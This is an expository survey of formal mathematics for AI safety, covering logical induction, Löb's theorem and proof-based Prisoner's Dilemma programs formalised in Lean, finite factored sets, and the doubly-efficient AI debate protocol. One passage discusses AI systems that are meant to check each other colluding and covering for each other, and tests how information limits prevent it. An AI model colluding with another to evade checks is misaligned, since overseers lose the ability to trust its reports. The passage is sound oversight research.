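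The criterion cannot supply a bound on N, because changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it is met. If a logical inductor's prices for the first million days were replaced with nonsense, such as $1 for every sentence and for its negation, a trader could make only a finite amount of money in that time, so the result would still be a logical inductor. A useful bound would have to come from analysing a particular algorithm, and the published one has only poor bounds. It finds its prices by brute force and has no way of deciding which computations are worthwhile. Its inventors call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Kosoy's programme requires convergence at a known rate, which logical induction doesn't provide.

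### What a machine-checked proof would need

Searches found no formalisation of logical induction in Lean, not even a partial one. They did not cover Rocq or Isabelle's archive of proofs.

Anyone starting a formalization would have to decide which criterion to write down. Under the 2016 definition, a market that used the limiting prices from the first day would not be a logical inductor, because some trader could exploit it. Abram Demski has described a weaker criterion, worked out largely by Sam Eisenstat, that permits constant prices. Demski recalls an unpublished result that a procedure meeting the weaker criterion for *every* deductive process also meets the original one, possibly under further technical assumptions. He thinks success on every process was always the property worth defining, because a market built for one process might owe its success to foreknowledge. The main 2016 theorem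 states that a suitable market exists for each process, but its proof gives a single procedure that works for any process, and a Lean statement could require that directly.

*The fixed-point theorem* is no longer an obstacle. According to Lean's *Brouwer fixed-point theorem*, an entry in a public list of problems, Mathlib does not contain it, but people have proved it in Lean outside Mathlib and in several other proof assistants. Isabelle's analysis library includes a proof, *Brouwer Fixpoint*, translated from the older proof assistant HOL Light. Lyu and Li (2026) prove the theorem in 4,768 lines of Lean in *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean*. They lay finer and finer grids over a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in any number of dimensions), use a counting argument to find a small cell that the map nearly fixes, and pass to the limit. They then extend the theorem to products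 of simplices. Logical induction needs the theorem for the k-dimensional cube formed by the prices of k sentences. This cube is a product of k line segments, which are one-dimensional simplices, so the extended theorem covers it.

AI systems have gone further and proved a generalisation of Brouwer's theorem to spaces that may have infinitely many dimensions. Lean's *Schauder fixed-point theorem* lists four solutions, all made with AI provers between 26 May and 1 June 2026. A proposal to add Brouwer's theorem itself to Mathlib was then under review. This would matter because proofs kept outside the library stop working as the library changes. In September 2024, on Lean's public forum, Johan Commelin and Joël Riou advised treating a proof from an earlier version of Lean as a detailed plan and writing a new one, since the library had changed so much.

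*Continuous trading strategies* look straightforward to formalize. Their formulas are finite expressions built from a handful of operations, so one could define them as a Lean data type and prove by induction that each represents a continuous function. Mathlib and Isabelle's analysis library both have the necessary facts about continuity and compactness.

*Encoding traders as programs* is harder. Mathlib's partial recursive functions, which Milovanov used for Kolmogorov complexity, describe what a program computes but not how long it takes. The trading firm needs a list of every efficiently computable trader, and no program can tell in general whether another runs in polynomial time. The usual solution is to list all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and to substitute an empty order whenever the program exceeds that time bound. The rest of the construction doesn't use the polynomials,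 so an author could prove the main theorem for an arbitrary computable list of traders and leave running times for later. Garrabrant and colleagues say that polynomial time is just a convenient choice. Even then, the theorem states that the market is computable, so defining the prices in Lean would not be enough. The author would also have to prove that the search, the budgets and the firm together amount to a program in Mathlib's formal sense.

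*The limit arguments* again require proofs about running times. Standard libraries already cover limits, but each theorem about inductors needs its own trader, with a proof that the trader is continuous and runs in polynomial time. The traders in the short versions of the arguments are usually not continuous. The one that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must be changed to buy gradually more as the price falls, and the proof must then account for what the trader owes as unfinished trades accumulate. The paper does this work over dozens of pages of appendices. Convergence, provability induction and the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies can be proved without formalising arithmetic, because their proofs treat sentences only as combinations of "and", "or" and "not". Self-trust needs a theory that can describe computer programs, including the one that sets the prices.

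## Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other

A theory of arithmetic that can describe computer programs can also describe a game between two programs that each have the other's source code. Such programs can cooperate in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where standard game theory predicts that both will defect. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about provability, makes this cooperation possible.

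The game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, played once. If both players cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 each.

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version where each player submits a program instead of a move, and each program reads the other's code before choosing. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. For example, CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and if one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. However, CliqueBot also defects against a copy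 of itself with one extra space in the file.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise, so its choice depends on what the opponent does rather than how the opponent is written. As long as PA proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot. The outcome is much less clear when FairBot plays itself. Both copies cooperate if a proof of cooperation exists and defect if none does, and each outcome looks consistent with the definition.

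### Löb's theorem

Write ⊢ φ for the claim that PA proves the sentence φ. Proofs can be coded as numbers, so there is also a sentence of arithmetic, □φ, that is true exactly when some number codes a PA proof of φ. The first is a claim that people make about PA, while the second can appear inside a PA proof. Löb's theorem is:

If ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

Löb's theorem says that PA proves □φ → φ ("if φ is provable in PA, then φ") only for sentences φ that it already proves, even though all its theorems are true. When φ is a contradiction, □φ → φ amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove a contradiction. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. It is also why an agent that acts only on PA proofs cannot prove in PA that everything a successor proves in PA will be true.

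The proof needs a sentence ψ that refers to its own provability. A standard construction in logic supplies one for any φ. Every line below is a theorem of PA, given the hypothesis □φ → φ.

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the construction of ψ.
2. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). Anyone with a proof of ψ can use line 1 to extend it.
3. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), because proofs of "X implies Y" and of X combine into a proof of Y.
4. □ψ → □□ψ. If a proof exists, PA can check it, and PA can prove that this is so.
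5. □ψ → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □ψ → φ, from line 5 and the hypothesis.
7. ψ, from lines 1 and 6.
8. □ψ, because line 7 is now a theorem and PA can check its proof.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

### Two FairBots

Barász and colleagues recommend treating the two players as separate programs, since the same argument then covers FairBots written in different languages. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". PA proves each of these lines:

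1. A ↔ □B, by the definition of FairBot 1.
2. B ↔ □A, by the definition of FairBot 2.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both gives a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1, 2 and 3.
5. A and B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So the proofs that the two programs search for exist, and both programs cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same argument to show that the pair is a program equilibrium. A player who submits a different program gets FairBot's cooperation only by cooperating in return, and so can't earn more than 2.

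Many people find this unsettling, because Löb's theorem seems to rule out mutual defection by magic. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* proves cooperation in about six lines of logic, instead of the eighteen needed to prove Löb's theorem and then use it. Let E be "everyone cooperates", and let each player cooperate exactly when it can prove □E → E. Since E trivially implies □E → E, a proof of E would give a proof of □E → E, and everyone would cooperate. That reasoning is itself a proof of □E → E, so everyone finds it and cooperates. The argument doesn't need the sentence ψ or line 4 of Löb's proof, but its players are slightly different from FairBot. *inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* also redefines fairness to make cooperation look natural, though proving its definition equivalent to the old one still requires Löb's theorem.

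### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everybody. It gets 2 for this when it could safely have defected and got 3.

PrudentBot corrects this with an additional check. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and a stronger theory, PA+1, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second check. Barász and colleagues prove that PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

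PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs PA+1 to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because FairBot defects only if it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can easily prove that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. Showing that no such proof exists therefore means showing that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do but PA+1 can do in one step. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it could not cooperate with itself.

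The statements use only □ and the ordinary logical connectives, so a decision procedure for that logic can determine the outcome of each match. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a Haskell program that does this fast enough to run tournaments between dozens of agents.

### Searches that end

The Haskell program works out what these agents would do without running them. The agents themselves can't be run, because a search through all possible proofs never finishes if there is no proof to find. FairBot facing DefectBot, for example, would never make a move. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch replaced FairBot with FairBot_k, which searches only proofs of length at most k and defects if none of them shows that its opponent will cooperate.

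The bound brings back the original worry in a sharper form. FairBot_k cooperates with its copy only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the copy cooperates. But the copy is itself searching through every proof of up to k symbols, so one might expect any such proof to be longer than k symbols.

Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for this case. Let φ[k] be a statement about the number k, and let □_k φ[k] mean that φ[k] has a proof of length at most k. If the proof system can prove □_k φ[k] → φ[k] for all k above some number, then φ[k] has a proof of length at most k for every sufficiently large k. The proof stays within this limit because it reasons about the search for a proof without carrying it out. One general argument covers every such k, and applying it to a particular k mostly means writing that number down, which takes about log k symbols, far fewer than k when k is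 large.

The theorem shows that a threshold for "sufficiently large" exists but does not give its value. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, poses the size of the threshold as an open problem for mathematicians. Even if the threshold were known, checking every proof up to that length would be infeasible in practice. Other researchers prefer programs that simulate the opponent but sometimes act without simulating, so that the simulations end. According to Levine, supporters consider this approach more robust.

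### The proofs in Lean

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, formalized proof-based games of this kind in Lean. It covers nine programs, which make 45 pairings, counting each program against itself. People proved what happens in the pairings, and Lean checked their proofs. The project then added an AI pipeline that takes a strategy described in ordinary language and produces a Lean-checked theorem about how the strategy fares. The pipeline reproved 40 of the 45 results by itself. The other five already had proofs written by people, so the pipeline failed because it couldn't find a proof, not because of a gap in the theory.

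Levine credits this work to Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, who have since published a much larger version in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein had already proved versions of Löb's theorem in Agda, another proof assistant. In Lean, a library called Foundation already contained Peano arithmetic and the coding of proofs as numbers, and a project called ModalAgents had formalised the programs of Barász and colleagues with unlimited searches. None of this earlier work tracked the length of proofs.

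Duclaux and colleagues' results rest only on Lean's usual three axioms. They do not declare the bounded version of Löb's theorem as an axiom, though that would have been a quick way to get proof lengths into Lean. They define a proof as a tree of deductions in PA extended with symbols for the two actions. Its length is essentially the number of symbols in the whole tree, counting the full statement at every step. The arithmetical formula □_k φ means that some number below a stated limit codes a proof of φ with length at most k. Programs are also numbers, so the proof system can refer to them. Readers who trust Foundation have ten further definitions to inspect.

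Line 4 of Löb's proof took the most work, about 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines. With lengths attached, it becomes the claim that if φ has a proof of length ℓ, then "φ has a proof of length ℓ" has a proof that isn't too long either. Critch had assumed that the length of this second proof grows only in proportion to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, so doubling ℓ can multiply the bound by about 65,000. This is enough because the argument applies the bound only to proofs that are very short compared with k. Until this bound was proved, Lean's verification that two FairBots cooperate had assumed the step.

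AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of those lines over about two months. The human authors designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure.

### An error and an open problem

This careful work revealed a mistake in the earlier literature. Critch, Dennis and Russell had stated that a program called DIMCID, short for "defect if my cooperation implies your defection", cooperates with CooperateBot. Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "the opponent defects". DIMCID searches for a proof of "if not p, then q", which is equivalent to "p or q", and defects if it finds one. A proof of p needs little added to become a proof of "p or q". So if p is provable, DIMCID defects, which makes p true. By the bounded Löb theorem, p is then provable for large k, so DIMCID defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot.

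The formal system also settled one of their open problems. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. The problem was to determine what happens when it plays FairBot_k, which Duclaux and colleagues call DupocBot. They noticed that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot_k's code turns it into CupodBot, and that the same swap turns any proof into another proof of equal length. The two programs must therefore do opposite things when they play each other. FairBot_k never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

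This argument depends on how they built the system. Their axioms state that the two actions are the numbers 0 and 1 without fixing which is which, and every symbol counts equally towards a proof's length. If they had coded cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, exchanging the two actions would have turned a true axiom into a false one, and the argument would have failed. They claim the result only for their own system, where a small choice in a definition made an open problem easy.

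### What happens to PrudentBot

Critch, Dennis and Russell also asked whether PrudentBot has a version with bounded searches. Duclaux and colleagues defined one that uses the same budget k for both of its checks. This version defects against CooperateBot, as it should, but whether it still cooperates with FairBot_k or with itself is unknown.

The trouble comes from the check that needed PA+1, where the bounded PrudentBot has to confirm, with a proof of at most k symbols, that FairBot_k's search of up to k symbols finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. This would give a proof of roughly k symbols that the system has no contradiction of length up to roughly k. Some proof of this exists for any fixed k, since there are only finitely many cases to check, but listing them all would take far more than k symbols. Logicians have known since around 1980 that the proof's length must be at least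 some small power of k, but they don't know whether a proof of about k symbols is possible.

If it isn't, then for large k the bounded PrudentBot defects against FairBot_k and other PrudentBots, so it loses the cooperation that Barász and colleagues proved for the original. A larger budget for the DefectBot check might help, but that would be a different program and would need its own theorem.

The same question affects other matches. In a table of twelve programs that doesn't include PrudentBot, Lean has checked definite outcomes for 69 of the 78 pairings. The theorems for the other nine give one outcome if a certain search succeeds and another if it fails.

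### Which programs would people choose?

Once the outcomes are known, choosing a program is an ordinary game whose moves are the programs. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* found a broad range of cooperative equilibria in its version of this game, whereas the original Prisoner's Dilemma has none.

Duclaux and colleagues give details for eight programs. They use slightly different payoffs: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and −1 for the victim. In some equilibria everybody cooperates, in others everybody defects, and in one the players cooperate with each other 11 times out of 18. Every fully cooperative equilibrium includes FairBot_k. For example, both players might choose CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and FairBot_k with probability 1/3. A player who switches to DefectBot then expects

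(2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × 0 = 2,

which is exactly what cooperating already pays. With any less FairBot_k in this mixture, DefectBot would come out ahead.

They also simulated populations in which programs with above-average scores become more common. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. When they added two "troll" programs, one of which cooperates with everyone except FairBot_k, the share ending in full cooperation fell to 97.5%. These figures assume that the undecided searches fail. If those searches succeed, 95.9% of populations in the eight-program game reach full cooperation. The results also depend on which programs are included and on every program having the same budget.

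Cooperation can be a problem when one AI system is meant to check or argue against another, as in some AI safety proposals, because the two could cover for each other. Duclaux and colleagues therefore tested how much programs need to know about each other to cooperate. They gave each program only a probability distribution over who its opponent might be, and had it cooperate if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with was high enough. In one set of tests, the threshold was 80% and the signals about the opponent reflected how it acts against the various programs. When these signals removed 47% or less of the uncertainty about who the opponent was, no equilibrium was fully cooperative. At 48%, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. The game was small and artificial, so the particular numbers mean little for real AI systems, but the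 jump suggests that limiting what such systems learn about each other could matter a good deal.

### Agents that cannot read each other's code

Companies seldom publish the inner workings of their AI systems, and nobody can yet prove much about a large neural network by reading its weights. *Lean-Verified Handshake*, by Ondras, considers agents that cannot inspect each other and must go through shared software. Each agent makes a binding declaration to the software about whether it will cooperate.

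The game here is the Stag Hunt. Two hunters each choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare. If both hunt the stag, they get 4 points each, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. Hunting a hare earns 3 points whatever the other hunter does. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates, but the hunters may still choose hares because those 3 points are guaranteed.

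A binding declaration can remove that risk. For example, a rule could send both hunters after the stag if both declare for it, and after hares otherwise. A hunter who declares for the stag then gets 4 or 3, while one who declares for the hare always gets 3. Ondras proves in Lean that with the shared software, declaring cooperation is never worse than declaring defection. The result covers any two-player game with the Stag Hunt's ordering of payoffs and a class of games with more players. The build also checks that the proofs use only Lean's standard axioms.

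FairBot gets its assurance from the opponent's code, whereas in Ondras's project it comes from an outside source of information, an "oracle", that has to be truthful. Ondras makes truthfulness an explicit condition in Lean, so anyone applying the theorem to a particular oracle must first prove that the oracle is truthful. The project includes one simple oracle that meets the condition and a counterexample that doesn't. It only sketches a design for using secure hardware or digital credentials as the oracle for real agents.

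## Finite factored sets: inferring time order from independence

AIXI's history comes already divided into actions and percepts, and FairBot is given its opponent's program, but Emmy has to divide up her world herself. She needs a list of variables before she can work out what causes what, and a mistake in the list will spoil the reasoning that follows. Choosing the variables is part of the problem of embedded world-models.

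Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference begins after this choice. It takes a list of variables with their joint probabilities and represents causes as arrows in a graph without loops. A rule called *d-separation* gives the independences that a graph implies. Comparing these with the independences in the data often shows which way an arrow points, and so which variable came first.

Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, does not need a list of variables to start from. He starts from a finite set of possible worlds with a probability for each, and treats every way of sorting the worlds into groups as a variable. Many of these variables are functions of one another, which causal graphs handle badly. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Factored space models*, using the average of several quantities. For example, let X be the energies of all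 the particles in a gas, Y the temperature, which depends only on their average, and Z a noisy thermometer reading. Once Y is known, X carries no further information about Z. Once X is known, Z carries no further information about Y, because X determines Y. Under the rules of d-separation, these two facts would make Z independent of X and Y together, so the thermometer reading would carry no information about the temperature. Since it does carry some, no graph has exactly the right independences.

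### Factorisations, histories and time

A *partition* divides a set into non-overlapping, non-empty parts. Three partitions of the two-bit strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 matter here:

- X, the first bit: {00, 01} and {10, 11}
- Y, the second bit: {00, 10} and {01, 11}
- V, whether the bits differ (X xor Y): {00, 11} and {01, 10}

A *factorisation* of a set is a collection of partitions, called *factors*, each with at least two parts, such that any choice of one part from each factor has exactly one element in common. X and V form a factorisation. For example, 10 is the only string whose first bit is 1 and whose bits differ. X and Y also form a factorisation, as do Y and V. The only other factorisation has a single factor, which puts each string in its own part.

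The size of the set is the product of the numbers of parts in its factors. Five is prime, so a set of five elements has only the factorisation with a single factor. A set of six has 61 factorisations, and a set of 24 has more than 4 × 10²¹. Garrabrant added the sequence of these counts to the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences in April 2021.

The *history* of a partition is the smallest set of factors whose values determine which part an element is in. There is always a unique smallest set, because if two sets of factors C and D each determine a partition, the factors they share also determine it. If two elements s and t agree on the shared factors, there is a "chimera" that copies s on the factors in C and t on all the others. The chimera agrees with s on C and with t on D, so all three are in the same part.

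Two partitions are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common. One partition is *before* another if its history is contained in the other's, and *strictly before* if the other's history is larger. With X and V as the factors, the history of X is {X}, the history of V is {V} and the history of Y is {X, V}, so X is strictly before Y. The word "before" makes sense because if the values of the factors became known one at a time, in any order, X would always be settled by the time Y was.

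### Two bits

Suppose that a noisy line carries one bit. The sent bit X is 1 with probability 0.3, and the line flips it with probability 0.1, whatever it is. The received bit is Y. The four strings have these probabilities:

| String | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

X and Y are dependent. A causal graph with only these two variables can have an arrow from X to Y or from Y to X, and both graphs fit any joint distribution of X and Y, so the data cannot determine the direction. But V, which records whether the line flipped the bit, is independent of X.

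Garrabrant shows that if X is orthogonal to V and V is not constant, then X is strictly before Y. H(X) denotes the history of X.

1. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in H(X) is in H(Y) or H(V).
2. X and V are orthogonal, so no factor in H(X) is in H(V). All of H(X) is therefore in H(Y).
3. X and Y together determine V, so the same argument with X and V exchanged shows that all of H(V) is in H(Y).
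4. V is not constant, so H(V) contains at least one factor. That factor is in H(Y) but not in H(X), so H(Y) is strictly larger.

The argument covers every *model*, meaning any finite set with a factorisation and a map from that set to the four strings. X and V therefore need not be the factors, and the true set may contain distinctions that nobody observes. Someone who thought of adding V to the causal graph as a third variable could also find the direction, since the data would then favour arrows from X and V into Y. Garrabrant's approach doesn't require anyone to think of V, because it already treats every partition as a variable.

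In a second example, with three bits, let Z be the third bit. Suppose that X is independent of V, and that X and V are each independent of Z given Y. Suppose also that Z depends on X and on V, and that Y does not completely determine Z. Then X is strictly before Y, and Y is strictly before Z. This example needs a model with more elements than the eight possible strings. Garrabrant's has twelve, because its third factor has three values: "the third bit is 0", "the third bit is 1" and "the third bit copies the second".

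He also reads the order as a guide to which concepts are basic. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. One could describe it by its number and by whether it is "bleen", meaning blue and 0 or green and 1. But number and colour come before bleen, which suggests that they are better concepts to think with. (Natural latents, covered later, are another approach to the question of which concepts are natural.)

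### When independence is a coincidence

The argument in the two-bit example starts from orthogonality, but the data only show independence. The same four probabilities could also arise in the reverse order. Y could come first, with a 34% chance of being 1, and X could then have about a 79% chance of being 1 if Y is 1 and about a 4.5% chance if Y is 0. Then X is not before Y, and X is independent of V only because the probabilities have those exact values. Inferring the order therefore requires assuming that the independence is not a coincidence, and Pearl's method needs a similar assumption.

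This can fail with two fair, independent coins. Let X and Y be the coins, and let V again be whether they differ. Any two of the three are independent. By step 1, H(X) is contained in the union of H(Y) and H(V). If all three pairs were orthogonal, H(X) would also share nothing with H(Y) or H(V), so it would be empty and X would be constant. Since X is not constant, no factored set can represent all three independences. Garrabrant had hoped to use a logical inductor's probabilities to work out which mathematical facts depend on which. He calls this case a major obstacle because sets of four equally likely possibilities will probably be common in that setting.

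### The fundamental theorem

The theorem that connects orthogonality to probability also covers conditional independence, so it needs histories *given* an event E. The factors in such a history must determine the variable within E. In addition, any values they take in E must be able to occur in E together with any values the remaining factors take there. For example, suppose E is the event that two coins match. The first coin alone determines its own value, but within E it also fixes the second coin's value, so the history of the first coin given E contains both coins. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if, for every value z of Z, their histories given z have no factor in common.

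A probability distribution *respects* the factorisation if its factors are independent, so that the probability of each element is the product of the probabilities of its parts. The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets is that X and Y are orthogonal given Z exactly when, in every distribution P that respects the factorisation,

P(x and z) · P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) · P(z)

for all values x, y and z.

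Garrabrant's proof turns each event into a polynomial. Give every part of every factor its own variable, multiply together the variables for the parts that contain a given element, and add up these products over the elements of the event E. Call the result Q(E). Replacing each variable by the probability of its part gives P(E). For two coins with variables h₁, t₁, h₂ and t₂, the polynomial of the whole set is

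h₁h₂ + h₁t₂ + t₁h₂ + t₁t₂ = (h₁ + t₁)(h₂ + t₂).

The polynomial for the event that the coins match is h₁h₂ + t₁t₂, which cannot be factored. How an event's polynomial factors thus shows which factors of the set the event links.

If X and Y are orthogonal given z, then Q(z) splits into a piece A that covers X's history and a piece B that covers everything else. Restricting to x changes only A, and restricting to y changes only B. Both sides of the equation are then products of the same four pieces, so they are equal.

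The other direction takes more work.

1. If the equation holds for every distribution that respects the factorisation, it also holds for the polynomials at all positive inputs, because one can rescale those inputs into probabilities. Two polynomials that agree at all positive inputs are identical, so Q(z) divides Q(x and z) · Q(y and z).
2. Suppose that some factor b is in both histories given z. Let p be the irreducible piece of Q(z) that contains b's variables.
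3. An irreducible polynomial that divides a product divides one of the two terms. So p divides Q(x and z) for every x, or Q(y and z) for every y. Otherwise one could pick an x and a y that both fail, and p would not divide their product.
4. Say that p divides Q(x and z) for every x. Then, within z, the factors that appear in p have no effect on the value of X. They cannot be in X's history given z, which contradicts the choice of b.

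### Factored space models

The 2024 paper rebuilds the theory on Cartesian products. Each world is a list of values, one from each factor, and variables are ordinary functions of those lists. The paper calls orthogonality *structural independence* and makes the link with causal graphs exact.

Any causal graph whose variables take finitely many values gives a factored space. The space has one factor for each variable and each combination of values its direct causes can take, and that factor records what the variable would be in that case. If X and Y are bits and the graph is an arrow from Y to X, there are three factors: Y, the value X takes if Y is 0, and the value X takes if Y is 1. X and V each depend on all three, so they are not structurally independent, which is why the reverse story about the noisy line needed a coincidence to make them independent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that,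 for the variables in the graph, structural independence agrees with d-separation, and one variable is strictly before another exactly when it is an ancestor of the other. The fundamental theorem then generalises the classical theorem about d-separation to variables that are functions of other variables. For some distributions, such as those of a three-valued variable and a function of it, a factored space can capture all the independences but no graph can.

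They also strengthen the theorem. If an independence holds for all distributions that respect the factorisation and lie in some small region around one of them, it holds for all distributions that respect the factorisation. Some arbitrarily small change in the probabilities therefore removes any accidental independence. For example, a fair coin and V stop being independent when the other coin becomes slightly biased.

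Matthias Mayer, one of the co-authors, found a second proof. Suppose that events A and B are independent given C in every distribution that respects the factorisation. Take two such distributions, P and Q, that differ in a single factor and give C a positive probability. Their average also respects the factorisation, so A and B are independent given C in all three. Multiplying out the three equations leaves

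(P(A | C) − Q(A | C)) · (Q(B | C) − P(B | C)) = 0,

so this change to the factor cannot affect both A and B. To extend this from one pair of distributions to every pair, Mayer moves gradually between pairs and uses the fact that a polynomial in one variable with infinitely many roots must be zero. The remaining step is to show that the history of A given C contains exactly the factors that can affect its probability.

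### Agents and observations

Factored sets followed an earlier theory of Garrabrant's, Cartesian frames. A Cartesian frame has a set of options for an agent, a set of options for its environment, and a rule for which world results from each pair. Garrabrant points out that this is in effect a two-factor model, except that a two-factor model doesn't record which factor is the agent. An agent that is part of a larger agent needs three factors, of which the smaller agent has one and the larger has two. He thinks factored sets keep many of the benefits of Cartesian frames and add a useful notion of time, which the frames mostly lacked.

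He also uses them to define observation without a screen between agent and world. Let A be the agent's choice and W everything it cares about. The agent *observes* an event E if A is orthogonal to whether E happens, and A is orthogonal to W given that E does not happen. The agent can then safely act as though E happens, since its choice can't affect E and makes no difference to W if E does not happen. Now suppose a predictor puts money in a transparent box only if it expects the agent to behave in a certain way. The agent can see the money, but it does not observe the box's contents in this sense, because its choice affects them.

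### Putting the theory into Lean

The theorem should be much easier to formalise than the results about AIXI, logical induction or bounded proof search, because the sets are finite, the definitions take a few pages, and there are no running times or infinite histories. The polynomial Q(E) is a finite sum of finite products, and Mathlib defines both over finite sets. The first proof would also need partitions, polynomials in many variables, and the fact that an irreducible polynomial dividing a product divides one of its factors. Mayer's proof would avoid that last fact but need more lemmas about probability distributions.

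The 2024 definitions look closer to ordinary Lean, where a list of values is a function from indices to values. But that paper's proofs often split the space into two smaller products and recombine them, which could cause the same type problems Marion had when formalising infinite histories. The chimera in the 2021 paper takes two elements of the set and returns an element of the same set, so it needs no conversion between types. The empty set would also need care, since it counts as a factored set and several of the 2021 proofs treat it separately.

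A web search found no Lean version of finite factored sets. It did not cover the proof assistants Isabelle, Rocq and HOL4, or any version of Cartesian frames, so a formalisation of either theory may exist. If nobody has formalised the theorem, that is probably because there is little to gain rather than because it is difficult. The theorem already has two quite different proofs, so a third check would add little confidence, and the questions Garrabrant left open in 2021 are about other problems. For example, he did not know whether any algorithm can always decide if a given time order follows from a given list of independences.

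The infinite case, which Garrabrant wants for continuous time and physics, still needed definitions. He conjectured that the theorem holds for finitely many factors of any size, but expected it to fail for infinitely many. For example, in an infinite row of independent coins, whether all are heads and whether all are tails both depend on every coin, so the two answers should not be orthogonal. Yet however biased the coins are, at least one of these events has probability zero, so the answers are always independent. Garrabrant listed three possible definitions of orthogonality. He preferred the one that first merges the factors into finitely many groups, because he conjectured that only this definition would keep the usual rules of independence.

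## Two published theorems translated into Lean: AI debate and Aumann's agreement theorem

Another proof of the factored-set theorem might add little, but people have translated two other theorems into Lean even though both also have proofs on paper. One is about AI systems that debate, and the other is about people who compare their beliefs. Together they are a fair test of how much work translation alone takes and what it yields.

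### A debate in front of a limited judge

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having two such systems debate in front of a human judge. Their mathematical model gave the debaters unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replaced that model with one in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

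The debate is about the result of a computation M, which takes T steps and ends in yes or no. M can be a set of instructions in plain English. One of the paper's examples is to review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out studies with clear flaws. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement, so M queries an *oracle*, a black box that represents human opinion. The oracle answers yes or no at random, with a probability that depends on the question. If three-quarters of people would see a flaw, it answers yes three-quarters of the time.

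Two *provers*, A and B, argue over whether M's answer is yes. Both can consult the oracle freely, because a trained model already knows a lot about how people judge things. The *verifier* V can consult it too, but each of V's questions takes up a person's time. Well-known results in complexity theory let a weak verifier check a single powerful prover, but they fail when the computation depends on a black box. Making two provers compete avoids this problem.

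If the oracle always gave the same answer to the same question, the debate would be simple. A would write out the whole computation, B would point to a wrong step, and V would check only that step. With a random oracle, A can cheat by misstating many probabilities very slightly. An error of 1/T at each of T steps is almost undetectable, but together these errors could reverse the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that M is *K-Lipschitz*. This means that if another oracle O′ never differs from the true oracle O by more than ε in its probability of answering yes to a question, then replacing O with O′ changes M's probability of ending in yes by less than K·ε.

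The debate builds up the computation one bit at a time. Let d be 150K, rounded up.

1. A states a probability p that the next bit is 1.
2. A and B each choose a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop the whole part, which gives an evenly distributed result as long as one of them chose at random. The next bit is 1 if the result is at most p.
3. B may object to p. V then puts the question to the oracle many times, and B wins if the observed frequency differs from p by at least 1/(4d). Otherwise A wins.
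4. If B never objects, the last bit is V's verdict.

The theorem assumes that M outputs yes with probability above 2/3 when yes is correct and below 1/3 when it isn't. If yes is correct, an honest A wins with probability at least 3/5 whatever B does. If it isn't, an honest B keeps A's chance of winning to at most 2/5. The honest provers' work grows roughly in proportion to K²·T·log T. The number of questions V asks the oracle grows with K² and doesn't depend on the length of the computation. It can still be large, since settling one objection takes about 20 million questions with the paper's constants and K = 1.

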